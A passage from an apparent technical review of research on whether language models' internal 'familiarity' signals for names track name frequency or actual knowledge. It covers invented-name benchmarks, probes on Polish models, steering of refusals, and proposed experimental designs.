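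For the least famous 10% of people, the classifier's AUROC was between 0.41 and 0.56 depending on the model, which is close to guessing. The same procedure generated these people's look-alikes, so those look-alikes presumably had rarer parts too. If the classifier had been detecting look-alikes by their rare parts, it should have worked on these names as well. Component frequency therefore probably explains little of the 0.95 AUROC for famous people. Full-string frequency could still explain much of it, because a famous face usually appears in training data with many captions that contain the full name.

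Some confounds remain. Alper and colleagues acknowledge that the look-alikes may suggest a different gender or ethnicity from the originals. On the SDXL models, the software also failed to find a usable face in about 6% of the pictures for look-alikes, compared with under 2% of pictures across the models overall. When this happened, Alper and colleagues excluded both names in the pair. A small change of spelling can also turn a name into an ordinary word, as in "Kathie Holes" for Katie Holmes.

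### Recombined names of things other than people

Jung and Gonen (2026) recombined parts on a much larger scale in *PHANTOMBENCH*, creating more than 62,000 non-existent terms and entities. For entities, they took frequent phrases from names in one category, such as "Battle for" from historical events, and attached less frequent words from the same category. The results include "Battle for Wagner" and the invented conference name "Methods in Intelligent Human".

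They then used infini-gram to search for every invented name, in four styles of capitalisation, in Dolma, an open collection of more than 2.3 trillion tokens, and kept only names with no matches. For a model trained on Dolma, such as OLMo-7B, the full names therefore have a training frequency of roughly zero, while the individual words are still familiar. For other models, this is an approximation.

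Jung and Gonen asked 21 models about the invented items, and another model judged whether each reply declined to answer or expressed enough doubt. The table gives the percentage of replies about invented entities that did neither, for four of the models:

| Model | Does it exist? | What is it? | When was it? | Where was it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 | 8 | 1 | 4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7 | 20 | 16 | 24 |
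| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29 | 29 | 33 | 36 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 86 | 77 | 85 |

Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, in which Ferrando and colleagues found known-entity and unknown-entity latents, usually declined to answer, even though the names were made up of familiar words. This suggests that their refusals depend on more than how common each part of a name is. General caution partly explains Llama's refusals, since it was also relatively likely to decline questions about common, real things.

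Gemma 3 12B answered most of the questions as if the entities were real. It could still have an internal familiarity signal, because a model can represent that a name is unfamiliar and answer anyway. Refusals are therefore only indirect evidence about activations. The models all date from 2025 or earlier.

Jung and Gonen also compared the invented items with rare real items, which had at most 15 matches in Dolma, and common ones, which had at least 500. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and dataset, refusal rates for invented items correlated at 0.755 with those for rare items, but at only 0.322 with those for common items. Rare items are low in both frequency and knowledge, so this result fits either explanation.

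The benchmark does not test people's names. Jung and Gonen used the PopQA question set as one of their sources, and they removed entities that were probably human to avoid privacy problems. Their method of recombining and then searching would still work for first names and surnames, but a person's name is harder to make unique than the name of a conference.

### Choosing which names to swap

A recombined name may belong to a real person. "Michael Duncan" is close to the name of Michael Clarke Duncan, who acted in *The Green Mile*, and "Wilson Brown" was the name of a US vice admiral in the Second World War. Less famous namesakes are even more likely. If 1 person in 100 has the first name and 1 in 2,000 has the surname, and the two are independent, about 1,700 people in a country of 340 million would have both. Google DeepMind's team searched the web for a sample of their recombined names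 and judged that real people with those names wouldn't change their results much.

Some swapped names happen to belong to real people, which raises the names' frequency and perhaps the model's knowledge of somebody with that name. This shrinks the contrast between real and swapped names, so it could hide a real effect but is unlikely to create one. A researcher can look up each swapped name in a corpus and ask the model about it, then exclude the names for which it produces correct facts. Excluding every name with a match, as Jung and Gonen did, would be stricter, but with people's names, the pairings that never occur in trillions of tokens are often the ones that sound strange.

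Unusual pairings of first and last names cause the opposite error. Swapping the surnames of José García and Hiroshi Tanaka gives José Tanaka and Hiroshi García. The contrast could then be positive because these combinations are culturally unusual, even if the model knew neither of the original people. Jung and Gonen had a related difficulty because people rated their invented entities as plausible as rare real ones but less specific.

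Swapping names only between people of similar background and age reduces this problem. Researchers can also repeat the test with real people the model has no information about. Their names also follow cultural patterns, so if the contrast between real and recombined names is as large for them as for celebrities, fame isn't needed to explain it.

Token counts are easier to control. A full swap uses the same four name parts on both sides, so the total number of tokens and the set of final tokens stay the same. Look-alikes and misspellings such as "Michael Joordan" lack this balance because the tokenizer may split the altered part into more pieces.

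A full swap can still create combinations of different lengths. If Michael is one token and another first name is three, the same surname starts at the second token after Michael and at the fourth after the other name. The model may also combine a short first name with a long surname differently from two long parts. Using two first names of equal token length and two surnames of equal token length removes these differences. Google DeepMind's stricter choice of using only single-token names also makes the mechanism easier to trace, but it limits the list mostly to frequent names. The results may not hold for rarer names, where the model has to assemble each part from several tokens before it can recognise a pairing.

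## Obscure real people, invented names and popularity scales

Recombined names keep the name parts constant, but some sound strange or belong to nobody. Another way to test a familiarity signal is to compare famous people with obscure real people, so that every name is genuine. Grzegorz Brzezinka did this in two studies, which he wrote alone and posted as preprints in July 2026. Preprints don't require peer review, and a brief search found no replication or critique by other researchers.

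*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* compares famous, obscure and invented names. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) uses a popularity scale instead of these groups.

### Famous, obscure and invented names in Bielik

Bielik is a family of Polish language models. Brzezinka tested four of them, with 1.5, 4.5, 7 and 11 billion parameters. He used the names of athletes, writers, musicians and cities, with 42 famous, 42 obscure but real and 42 invented names in each category. The athletes include the famous footballer Robert Lewandowski and the invented "Roman Lewandowicz". Each model answered 504 questions of the form "Who is X?" and was told to reply in one sentence.

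The groups reflect how famous the people are, not what information the models can produce about them. Brzezinka checked the models' answers separately, and only for athletes.

He measured how widely activity spreads over the neurons in the MLP part of a layer. His idea was that a known name activates a few neurons strongly, while an unknown one activates many neurons weakly. If $a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$, its share of the total squared activation is

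$$p_i = \frac{a_i^2}{\sum_j a_j^2}$$

The inverse participation ratio (IPR) and the spectral entropy $S$ both summarise these shares:

$$\text{IPR} = \sum_i p_i^2 \qquad\qquad S = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

Suppose a layer has four neurons. If their activations are all 1, each share is 0.25, the IPR is 0.25 and the entropy is 1.39. If the activations are 3, 1, 1 and 1, the first neuron's share is 0.75, the IPR rises to 0.58 and the entropy falls to 0.84. The quantity 1/IPR is roughly the number of neurons in use, which is 4 in the first case and 1.7 in the second.

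Neither measure needs labelled examples, unlike a probe, but Brzezinka used the labels to choose the best layer. He also trained linear probes on the hidden states for comparison.

A few very large activations can dominate both measures, so he first capped activations at the 99th percentile. He tried three other settings on the smallest model. The signal remained in all of them, with AUROCs of at least 0.84 at the best layer, but the 99th-percentile cap gave the highest scores. Individual layers were less stable. At layer 22, the entropy's AUROC fell from about 0.94 to 0.51, about chance, when he capped the top 5% of activations instead of the top 1%.

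### Why the last token of the question

Earlier studies usually measured activations at the last token of the name, but Brzezinka measured them at the last token of the question, several tokens later. An invented string can produce unusual activations at the name simply because its tokens are rare. At the end of the question, the current token is the same for every name, and the model could already have combined the name with the rest of the question.

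This choice is more cautious, and it meant giving up the nominally higher scores at the name. But it doesn't remove name frequency from the signal, because attention can carry forward both how common the name is and facts about the person.

### Three comparisons between athletes

The table gives AUROCs for the athletes. The dispersion column gives the range over the four models, using the better of the two measures for each model. The last two columns show how well the number of tokens in the name alone separates the groups. The two smaller models tokenize text differently from the two larger ones.

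| Comparison | Dispersion | Linear probe | Token count, smaller models | Token count, larger models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous and invented | 0.95–0.98 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Famous and obscure real | 0.97–1.00 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Obscure real and invented | 0.70–0.82 | 0.82–0.91 | 0.52 | 0.64 |

Brzezinka considers the second row his best evidence that the signal reflects familiarity and not the oddness of invented strings. The inference is sound, because both groups consist of real Polish names that a detector of fake-looking names could hardly tell apart, and token count barely separates them in the larger models.

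The third row is a check in the other direction. Brzezinka expected the AUROC to be near 0.5 if only familiarity mattered. He attributes the higher value to some remaining property of the invented names, such as how plausibly Polish they look, or to partial familiarity with the real ones.

However, 0.5 is too low a baseline for the dispersion scores, because each is the best result over many layers and two measures, and he counted a separation in either direction as a success. When he shuffled the labels for the famous and invented athletes and repeated the whole selection, the best AUROC averaged about 0.65, and 5% of the shuffles exceeded 0.70 to 0.72, depending on the model. The third row has groups of the same size, so its baseline should be similar. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's score of 0.699 could easily be chance. The two largest models' scores of 0.82 and 0.81 are unlikely to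 be chance, as are the probe scores, which are all well above their own shuffled baselines of 0.72 to 0.74. This means something besides fame affects the activations at the end of the question, at least in the larger models.

Brzezinka treats 0.70–0.82 as an upper limit on how much the form of the names could contribute to the first row. This assumes that famous names resemble obscure ones in form. In the smaller models, token count alone separates the two groups with an AUROC of 0.69, so the resemblance is only partial. One possible reason is that tokenizers tend to keep frequently written names whole, and newspapers often print the surnames of famous athletes.

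### What obscure real names leave open

Famous and obscure athletes differ both in how often their full names appear in text and in how much information that text gives about them. A model that only tracked how often "Robert Lewandowski" appeared would separate the two groups just as well as one that had stored the fact that he played football. Comparing very famous people with very obscure ones maximizes both differences.

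Component frequency isn't ruled out either, because Brzezinka didn't match the groups on how common the first names and surnames are. Even if he had matched them using a population register, famous athletes' surnames would still occur more often in the training text because of the athletes themselves. *What's in a name?* had the same problem with Jagger and Otway.

The results for writers, musicians and cities were similar. Dispersion separated famous from invented names with AUROCs of about 0.95 to 1.00, and famous from obscure ones at 0.96 or above. A probe trained on one kind of person worked on the others with AUROCs of at least 0.985, so it can't have been detecting something specific to sport. But a signal of name frequency would transfer too, and the same caveat applies to the latents in Gemma 2.

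Probes sometimes transferred much worse between people and cities, with an AUROC as low as 0.64. Questions about cities began with the Polish for "what is" instead of "who is". When Brzezinka used the same neutral question for both, a probe trained on writers had an AUROC of at least 0.999 on cities. A probe can therefore partly learn the wording of the question, even when it is supposed to measure something about the name.

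### A strong signal in models that get the facts wrong

Brzezinka had each model answer every athlete question five times, and another language model, Claude Opus 4.8, judged the answers. The table gives the number of famous athletes, out of 42, for whom the model met each standard, and the probe's AUROC for separating famous athletes from invented ones.

| Parameters | Probe AUROC | All five fully correct (strict judge) | All five acceptable (lenient judge) | At least three acceptable (lenient judge) |
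|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.991 | 0 | 6 | 19 |
| 4.5 billion | 1.000 | 2 | 16 | 36 |
| 7 billion | 0.990 | 10 | 24 | 34 |
| 11 billion | 0.997 | 19 | 33 | 41 |

The signal was already near its maximum in the smallest model, which didn't answer consistently and correctly about any athlete. Brzezinka concludes that the signal and the reliability of the answers can't be two measures of the same quantity.

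The flat line for the signal is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If a small model had learned two facts about every famous athlete and a large one twenty, and neither had learned anything about the invented athletes, a perfect measure of knowledge would have an AUROC of 1.0 in both models. Brzezinka acknowledges that the comparison is too easy to show whether familiarity grows with model size.

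The rise in correct answers is also steeper than the underlying improvement, because all five answers have to pass. A model that is right 80% of the time, independently on each attempt, gets all five right about 33% of the time, while one that is right 95% of the time does so about 77% of the time. The strict count also includes some errors unrelated to knowledge, since a cut-off answer or a verdict the software couldn't read could count as wrong.

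The last column makes a better test. In the smallest model, 23 of the 42 famous athletes failed even the most lenient standard. Suppose the signal had been high for the 19 who passed, and no different from that of an obscure athlete for the other 23. The AUROC for famous against obscure athletes would then be about

$$\tfrac{19}{42} \times 1 + \tfrac{23}{42} \times 0.5 \approx 0.73$$

The probe's AUROC for that comparison was at least 0.998, so the signal must have been high for nearly all the famous athletes, including those the model usually gave wrong answers about.

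We would expect this if the signal depended on name frequency, since a small model and a large one can see the same names equally often but remember different amounts. But the result doesn't rule out vaguer knowledge of the person. The smallest model may know that someone is a Polish ski jumper and then invent a medal. In Li's data, models got 37–47% of questions about years wrong, compared with under 1% of questions about capitals, so even a one-sentence biography that includes a date can easily fail a strict judge.

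Brzezinka also compared athletes within the famous group whom the model described correctly with those it got wrong. The signal did much worse here. Where both groups had at least eight athletes, dispersion had AUROCs of 0.68 to 0.78. With so few names, picking the best layer could produce roughly these scores by chance. Probe scores ranged from 0.58 to 0.93. The highest was for the 11-billion-parameter model, but that comparison had only 9 athletes in one group and 33 in the other, and Brzezinka calls the result suggestive at most.

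A signal of string frequency would probably also fail this test, or pass it only weakly, because all 42 names are frequent, but a signal of detailed knowledge should pass. The result is therefore some evidence against the idea that these activations reflect how much the model can correctly say about a person, although 42 names are too few to settle the question.

The models' answers showed none of this caution. Across 2,520 answers about athletes, two-thirds of them about obscure or invented people, the four models refused twice and hedged once. The instruction to answer in one sentence may have discouraged refusals.

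### The same Polish names in Gemma 4

To check whether the findings were unique to Bielik, Brzezinka put the same questions to two of Google's Gemma 4 models. Gemma isn't specifically a Polish model, and it did poorly on the athletes. The larger version, with 12 billion parameters, met the strict standard for only 7 of the 42 famous ones.

The signal was also weaker. Dispersion's score for separating famous from invented names averaged 0.83 in the smaller Gemma model and 0.91 in the larger. The score was above 0.9 for cities and writers but between 0.66 and 0.87 for athletes and musicians, many of whom are famous mainly in Poland.

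This helps show that the signal depends on the model as well as the list of names. If it came entirely from the names' spelling, there would be no obvious reason for Polish athletes to look less distinctive in Gemma. Brzezinka writes that a frequency-based account predicts this result, and also that the signal "tracks what the model knows". Both readings fit, because a volleyball player famous only in Poland presumably appears less often in Gemma's training text than in Bielik's, and so do the facts about her.

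### Grading names by pageviews

Comparing famous names with obscure ones can't show whether a signal rises gradually with popularity or switches on above some level. For *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, Brzezinka divided 1,200 real Polish athletes, writers, musicians and cities into ten groups by Wikipedia pageviews and added invented names. He tested twelve models from four families: Bielik and PLLuM, which are adapted to Polish, and Gemma 4 and Qwen3, which are not.

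He trained probes to recognise real names, using the most popular groups as the positive examples, and then correlated each probe's score with pageviews:

| Model family | Rank correlation with pageviews |
|---|---|
| Bielik and PLLuM | 0.28 to 0.57 |
| Gemma 4 and Qwen3 | 0.11 at most |

The correlations depended more on whether a model had been adapted to Polish than on its size. Name frequency alone could produce this pattern, because people write more about popular entities and a model adapted to Polish is trained on more of that writing. Brzezinka also notes that some correlation is built into the method, because the probes' training examples of real names came from the popular end of the scale.

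The low correlations in Gemma and Qwen are harder to interpret. The probes still separated real from invented names, with AUROCs of 0.87 in Gemma-4-12B and 0.86 in Qwen3-14B. The first study had found that Gemma-4-12B separated famous from obscure Polish names with an average AUROC of about 0.95, so this model appears to contain information related to fame, at least at the extremes.

The probe in the second study may have learned how natural names look rather than how familiar they are. Either cue can separate popular names from invented ones, and naturalness may be more useful if the model's familiarity with Polish names is weak, as it seems to be in Gemma. Obscure real names also look natural, so a probe that used this cue would separate real names from invented ones but have almost no correlation with pageviews.

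Brzezinka tested how well spelling alone separates real names from invented ones. A classifier given only short character sequences from the names had an AUROC of up to 0.79, compared with 0.86 to 0.93 for the probes in the four models he examined most closely. Length and token count reached at most 0.61. The probes therefore used more than simple spelling patterns, but some of the difference could come from how common the first names and surnames are, which he didn't control for.

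Models outside the Polish families are unlikely to be generally insensitive to popularity. In *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026) compared pageviews with the probabilities that 22 models, including earlier Gemma and Qwen versions, assigned to the names of possible answers to English questions. The rank correlation averaged 0.70. The probability of a name is by definition a property of the string, so the result also illustrates how closely pageviews can follow exposure to a name, without reference to facts about its bearer.

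In two of the families, Brzezinka replaced the Polish wording of the question around each name with English, and the probes kept 96–101% of their AUROC. He left the names unchanged, so this test can't distinguish a signal that responds to the person from one that responds only to the name string.

### Before and after more Polish text

Two PLLuM models started out as general-purpose models, which their developers then trained further on Polish text. Brzezinka compared each with the model it came from:

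| Original model | Correlation before | Correlation after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| Mistral-NeMo-12B | 0.10 | 0.28 |

This is more informative than comparing different families, because the architecture and size stay the same. It also rules out explanations based only on fixed properties of the names. Famous names may be shorter or easier to spell than obscure ones, but that was equally true before the extra training, so it can't explain the increase.

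The extra text would have contained more occurrences of popular Polish names and more facts about the people and places. Either could have raised the correlation. To separate the two effects, a developer would have to add text that repeats some names without giving any facts about the people or places they refer to.

The PLLuM versions Brzezinka tested had also been trained to follow instructions, which could have changed what the hidden state contains at the end of a question. A model trained on more Polish text may also represent all Polish names more consistently, which would make any probe less noisy. With only two before-and-after pairs, it is hard to say how large the typical effect would be.

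### Predicting errors beyond pageviews

Brzezinka tested whether the familiarity signal is more than another measure of popularity by comparing two statistical models of which questions a language model gets wrong. The first used the logarithm of pageviews and the kind of entity, and the second also used the familiarity score. Adding the score improved the predictions for Bielik-11B (p = 0.013) and Qwen3-14B (p < 0.001), which it should not have done if the signal measured only popularity.

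He takes this to mean that popularity doesn't fully explain why the signal and the errors are correlated. That's correct if "popularity" means pageviews. But pageviews are an imperfect measure of how often a name appeared in a model's training data, so controlling for them leaves some differences in exposure.

Suppose two retired swimmers each get 1,000 pageviews a year. One was in the news throughout her career and is named 5,000 times in the training text, while the other is named 50 times. A signal that only counted names would be higher for the first swimmer, and the model would also be more likely to answer correctly about her, since some of the mentions would have included facts. The signal would help predict errors even after accounting for pageviews, without containing any knowledge of either swimmer.

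Such gaps are probably common. Brzezinka counted views over a recent 12-month period, after the models' training data ended. Mozafari and colleagues counted views from July 2015 to December 2024, when the training text they were studying ended, so that later surges of interest wouldn't affect the comparison. Even so, pageviews had almost no correlation with name counts among the 200 people who appeared least often in the text. Brzezinka's lower groups presumably contain many people who are rarely named in training text, and the lowest includes articles with no views.

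The result for Qwen also depends on few correct answers. Brzezinka evaluated five attempts for each of 240 real entities, and Qwen was right in most attempts for only seven of them. A p-value that depends on so few cases can be misleading. Bielik-11B had more correct answers, with an error rate of 84%, but its result was less clear-cut.

### Steering refusals in Gemma-4-12B

Gemma-4-12B was the only one of the models Brzezinka examined closely that regularly declined to answer, which let him test whether the signal affects refusals. He returned to the 42 famous, 42 obscure and 42 invented athletes. At layer 30, he averaged the hidden states for the famous names, subtracted the average for the other two groups, and scaled the result to length 1. This gave a familiarity direction $d$, which he added to the hidden state $h$ at every token while the model wrote its answer:

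$$h \;\rightarrow\; h + \alpha\,\frac{\lVert h \rVert}{\sqrt{3840}}\,d$$

Here $\lVert h \rVert$ is the length of the hidden state, 3,840 is the number of values in it, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. A positive $\alpha$ makes the name seem more familiar to the model, and a negative one makes it seem less so. The percentages are the share of athletes for whom the model refused to answer:

| Athletes | No steering | More familiar ($\alpha = 8$) | Less familiar ($\alpha = -24$) |
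|---|---|---|---|
| Famous | 24% | 0% | 100% |
| Obscure real | 81% | 0% | Not reported |
| Invented | 64% | 0% | Not reported |

The model wrote fluent biographies of people who don't exist when the direction was turned up, and refused to answer questions about any of the famous athletes when the direction was turned down.

Since $\sqrt{3840}$ is about 62, the addition at $\alpha = 8$ was about 13% of the hidden state's length, and at $\alpha = -24$ about 39%. Ferrando and colleagues used much larger additions in Gemma 2, around twice the hidden state's length. Even so, random directions of the same size reduced the model's output to nonsense at the strengths where the familiarity direction fully controlled refusals.

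The random directions never caused a refusal, so disturbing the model doesn't by itself explain the effect. But they are a weak control for what the direction represents, because a model that writes nonsense can't recognisably refuse. A direction built from another meaningful property, such as how common a surname is, would be a better comparison.

The familiarity direction contains every average difference between famous names and the rest, including how often the names occur, how natural they look and what the model knows about the people. Adding the direction changes all of these, so a mechanism that refused whenever a name was infrequent would respond in the same way. Brzezinka acknowledges that the direction may include popularity and the form of the names. He also built and tested the direction on the same athletes. When he built it from some of the athletes and tested it on the others,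 it separated famous from unfamiliar names about as well as before, with an AUROC of 0.80, but he didn't repeat the steering with this split.

The refusals without steering count against the explanation that the model refused because a name looked strange. If that were the reason, it should have refused most often for the invented athletes, but it refused for 64% of them and 81% of the obscure real ones. With 42 names in each group, that difference could be chance.

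Refusals also depended on the subject of the question. In the larger set of names, Gemma-4-12B declined to answer 52–64% of questions about real athletes, writers and musicians but only 3% of those about real cities. Brzezinka attributes this to a general caution about biographies. Bielik, PLLuM and Qwen3 never refused in that test (1,600 answers from one model in each family), although probes could separate real from invented names in all of them.

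## Common names with no known bearer, and famous people with rare names

Tests with recombined names or obscure athletes can't separate how often a full name appears in the training text from how much the model has learned about the person, because both are low for the unfamiliar names. A common name can separate them if it appears often in the training text but the model has no information about anyone with that name.

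Suppose 2,500 private individuals share a name that appears 3,000 times in the training text, in race results, wedding notices and staff directories. A minor celebrity's name also appears 3,000 times, mostly in articles about her. A signal that depended on how often the full name appeared would be equally high for both names, while one that depended on knowledge of a person would be high only for the celebrity's name.

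In the mixture account, the celebrity's score minus the shared name's score is

$$s_1 - s_2 = w_1(C_1 - C_2) + w_2(F_1 - F_2) + w_3(K_1 - K_2)$$

Matching the full-string counts makes the middle term zero, but the component term remains. Names with thousands of bearers nearly always have common parts, so $C_2$ will usually be larger than $C_1$. That bias favours the shared name, so a higher score for the celebrity is more convincing.

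The pairing of first name and surname has the opposite bias. Suppose the shared name and the celebrity's name each occur 3,000 times in a corpus of 1 billion name mentions. If each part of the shared name occurs 1 million times, chance would pair them 1,000 times, giving a PMI of 1.6 bits. If the celebrity's first name occurs 100,000 times and her surname 10,000 times, chance would pair them once, giving a PMI of 11.6 bits. A signal that depended on how strongly the first name predicts the surname would then be higher for the celebrity even if the model knew nothing about her.

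It is therefore best to match the frequency of first names and surnames as well as full names. This means choosing minor celebrities with ordinary names and accepting that some mentions of those names will refer to other people.

### Building the set

*Embers of Autoregression* (2023), which studies how training on next-word prediction shapes models' errors, offers a useful template for matching counts. It sorted people into four sets of 100 by how often their full names appeared in a sample of C4: at least 2,000 times, 200–1,999, 20–199 and 5–19. It also matched birth dates across the sets, so questions about birth dates have the same answers in each set. For example, the eighteenth person in every set was born on September 27, 1972.

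The template needs two changes for this test. Its sets included only names that lead to a single person on Wikipedia, so they left out the shared names the test depends on. The count ranges are also wide, since a name with 200 mentions falls in the same set as one with 1,900. Pairing individual names with nearly equal counts would match frequency more closely.

Sui and colleagues removed names that their documents mentioned only in passing when they searched for people a model would hardly know. Passing mentions are ideal for the common-name test because they repeat a name without giving the model any facts to learn.

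The next step is to check that no bearer dominates the mentions, which the entropy over bearers measures. If a researcher labels 200 random mentions and the most frequent bearer accounts for four, that person's share is about 2% and very probably no more than 5%. For longer lists of names, an entity-linking program would do the labelling, and the researcher would first need to test it. The test could use *Namesakes: Ambiguously Named Entities from Wikipedia and News* (2021), a dataset unrelated to Alper and colleagues' study of image models. In its 4,148 Wikipedia passages, people marked 21,426 mentions as referring to a particular article's subject and 7,417 as referring to something else with the same or a similar name.

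A model may know someone with a common name even if that person accounts for only a small share of the name's mentions. A local politician with 2% of 3,000 mentions has 60, and Kandpal and colleagues found that BLOOM could answer a quarter of the questions that had only about ten relevant documents in its training data. The researcher therefore also has to question the model to find out whether it knows anyone with the name.

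NameRank's scoring rule would give the wrong result when checking whether a model knows of anyone with a given name. Li and Shi describe one person and give no credit for a fluent biography of somebody else. If the model described a different, real bearer, NameRank would count the answer as a failure, but the name would no longer belong in the "no known bearer" group. The question should give only the name, and the judge should accept facts about anyone who has it.

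A made-up claim about a person with a common name is likely to be true of somebody, since 2,500 people with the same name will include teachers, nurses and people born in Ohio. Only a combination of facts that fits one person, such as an occupation, an employer and a town, is good evidence that the model has information about a particular bearer. Researchers can also sample many answers, and if the occupation changes every time, the answers are probably guesses.

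Refusals complicate this check, and for people they can depend on how the question is worded. *To Know or Not To Know?* (2024) tested names with several meanings, such as Versace, which is both a company and a person. Models did better when asked for the date of birth "for X" than "for a person X", and they often declined to answer the second wording. GPT-3.5, for example, replied that it couldn't give a date of birth for "a person Versace". When asked to confirm information they had supplied earlier, models denied it most often for people. Fill-in prompts, such as "Kevin Murray was born in", should again help.

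### What rare famous names can test

Hardly anyone shares Arnold Schwarzenegger's name, but newspapers have printed it so often that neither the full name nor the surname is rare in text. His case is therefore a weaker test than it seems when contrasted with Wilson Brown's.

Names like Arnold Schwarzenegger's can rule out a familiarity signal that follows how common a name is. They can also test whether the signal depends on the last token, because a tokenizer may end a long surname with a fragment that appears in many unrelated words. They can weaken the explanation that the signal follows how often the first name and surname each occur, but only to the extent that "Wilson" and "Brown" occur more often in text than "Arnold" and "Schwarzenegger". How often the full name occurs remains a good explanation for the signal.

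Comparing famous people with each other would be more informative. A researcher could pair someone who has a rare surname with someone who has a common one, as Valentine and colleagues did with M. Jagger and M. Jackson, and match them on full-string count and on how many questions the model answers correctly. Any remaining difference in the signal would come mainly from the parts of the name or from competition between bearers. This comparison would not help much to determine whether the signal reflects exposure to a full name or knowledge of a person, because both are high for all the people compared.

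### People whom text rarely names but describes in detail

The most decisive case is someone whose name appears rarely but always with many facts. An obituary, for example, may name its subject once and then use "she" for 800 words. Suppose a botanist's name appears 40 times in the training text, always in articles like this, and the model can answer questions about her. A conference delegate's name appears 4,000 times in attendance lists, and the model can't answer any questions about him. A signal that tracks how often the full name appears would be higher for the delegate, while one that tracks knowledge of the person would be higher for the botanist. Because the two accounts predict opposite rankings, the researcher doesn't need to match the name counts exactly.

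String counts alone are not enough to find such people. *LMEnt* (2025), a set of tools for tracing what models learn from their training text, marks whether each mention uses an explicit name ("Donald Trump"), an alias ("the 47th president") or a pronoun. A researcher could use these labels to look for people who are mentioned much more often by pronoun or alias than by name. *LMEnt* also compared these forms for facts the models got right and wrong, and its results suggest that the form of a mention affects what a model learns. Facts about the botanist may therefore be harder to learn than their number implies, since the model has to connect each "she" to a name several sentences earlier.

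The set would probably be small. The model will fail the questions about most people with 40 mentions, and some of the people it answers correctly about will have more mentions than the count shows, perhaps under a nickname or a different spelling. The researcher would have to search for those forms too before concluding that the name was rare.

### One name, two people

A stricter design keeps the name string fixed and changes the person. The prompt describes either a famous or an unknown bearer and then gives the same name:

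- The Chicago Bulls guard who won six NBA titles was Michael Jordan.
- The plumber who fixed our boiler in Leeds was Michael Jordan.

The name's frequencies, tokens and PMI are all the same in both sentences, so a signal that depended only on the name would have the same value in both.

The description has to come before the name because the model processes text from left to right. If the sentences began "Michael Jordan, who won six NBA titles" and "Michael Jordan, who fixed our boiler", the activations at "Jordan" would be identical, so the researcher would find no difference there, whatever the signal represented.

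The two descriptions also differ in other ways. The first mentions a famous team, and that could raise the signal for any name that follows. To remove this effect, the researcher can put a name with no famous bearer, such as Keith Jordan, after the same descriptions and subtract:

| Name | After the Bulls description | After the plumber description | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | 9 | 6 | 3 |
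| Keith Jordan | 5 | 4 | 1 |

With these invented scores, the description alone accounts for 1 of the 3 points, leaving 2 that are specific to Michael Jordan.

Even those 2 points could reflect frequency, because text about the Bulls often contains the words "Michael Jordan". The model may have learned that the name is likely in that context without connecting it to any stored facts. A better test would use a description that seldom appears beside the name, such as "the man who spent 1994 playing minor-league baseball in Alabama". The description must still be familiar enough for the model to identify him.

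*Evaluating Entity Disambiguation and the Role of Popularity in Retrieval-Based NLP* (2021) is a source of suitable names. It collected groups of about three entities that share a name and used Wikipedia pageviews to measure their popularity. On average, only two in each group had facts the researchers could ask about. All the entities have Wikipedia entries, so a model may still know the less popular ones. To test a name with a private person, such as a plumber, a researcher has to invent the description.

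If the signal stays high for the plumber, it may depend on the string, or the model may have mistaken the plumber for the basketball player. A similar mistake occurred in *When Names Cross Scripts* (2026), where the task was to decide whether two records from the Mongol world concern the same person. Qwen3-8B was right 94.4% of the time with only the historical context, but 88.0% when the names were added. All 13 of its errors with names were false matches between different people, and it had correctly told ten of those pairs apart without the names.

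The researcher should therefore ask the model about the person after each sentence. If the answer is that the plumber played basketball, that sentence can't be used to measure the signal for an unknown bearer. Descriptions that contradict the celebrity's life should prevent most of these mistakes, since Wang and Song's models substituted the celebrity's occupation only when the text allowed it.

### How mentions of shared names cluster

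The design can only work if the hidden state at the end of a name depends on which bearer the context describes. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, provide evidence that it does. They took 164,516 sentences mentioning 7,877 entities, including people, places and organisations, and repeated each sentence so that the model had already read the words after the name when it reached the second copy. They then recorded the hidden state at the last token of each mention in that copy.

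They then averaged the hidden states for each entity to get its centre, and assigned every mention to the nearest centre. Purity is the share of mentions assigned to a centre that belong to the most frequent entity there. Inverse purity is the share of an entity's mentions that are assigned to its own centre. Suppose Oxford University has ten mentions, and nine are assigned to its centre along with three mentions of the city. The purity is $9/12 = 0.75$, the inverse purity is 0.9, and their harmonic mean (the F1 score) is about 0.82.

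Sakata and colleagues did this separately for shared names, such as "Georgia" for the country and the US state, and for varied names, where one entity has several. They plotted F1 against how ambiguous or how varied the names were and reported the area under the curve. It is roughly an average F1, not an AUROC. The table gives the score at each model's best layer and the scores of three baselines:

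| Source of the vectors | Shared names | Varied names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| FastText (one fixed vector per word) | 0.35 | 0.61 |
| One random vector per name | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| A new random vector per mention | 0.67 | 0.00 |

For shared names, the models did far better than any method that gives a name the same vector everywhere. Surprisingly, vectors with no information scored 0.67. Sakata and colleagues treat this score as spurious, because vectors that differ at every mention also differ between entities. But each mention also helps to set the centre of its own entity, which may raise the models' scores too. The models' advantage over chance is probably smaller than the comparison with 0.38 suggests.

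Before measuring distances, Sakata and colleagues reduced the hidden states to 20 dimensions with linear discriminant analysis, which uses the entity labels to find directions that separate the entities. This step also makes high scores easier to reach. The scores show that identity information is easy to extract from the hidden states, but not that it is the main information they contain.

In Llama 2 7B, the score for shared names rose from 0.38 before the first layer to 0.81 after it, and to 0.87 by layer 8. One layer seems early for the model to have identified which person a sentence is about. By then, attention has mixed in information from other words, so part of the separation may reflect the topic of the sentence. The representation of "Oxford" in a sentence about an election would differ from that in a sentence about a professor even if the model had no information about either.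 None of the baselines included the surrounding words, so they don't measure this effect.

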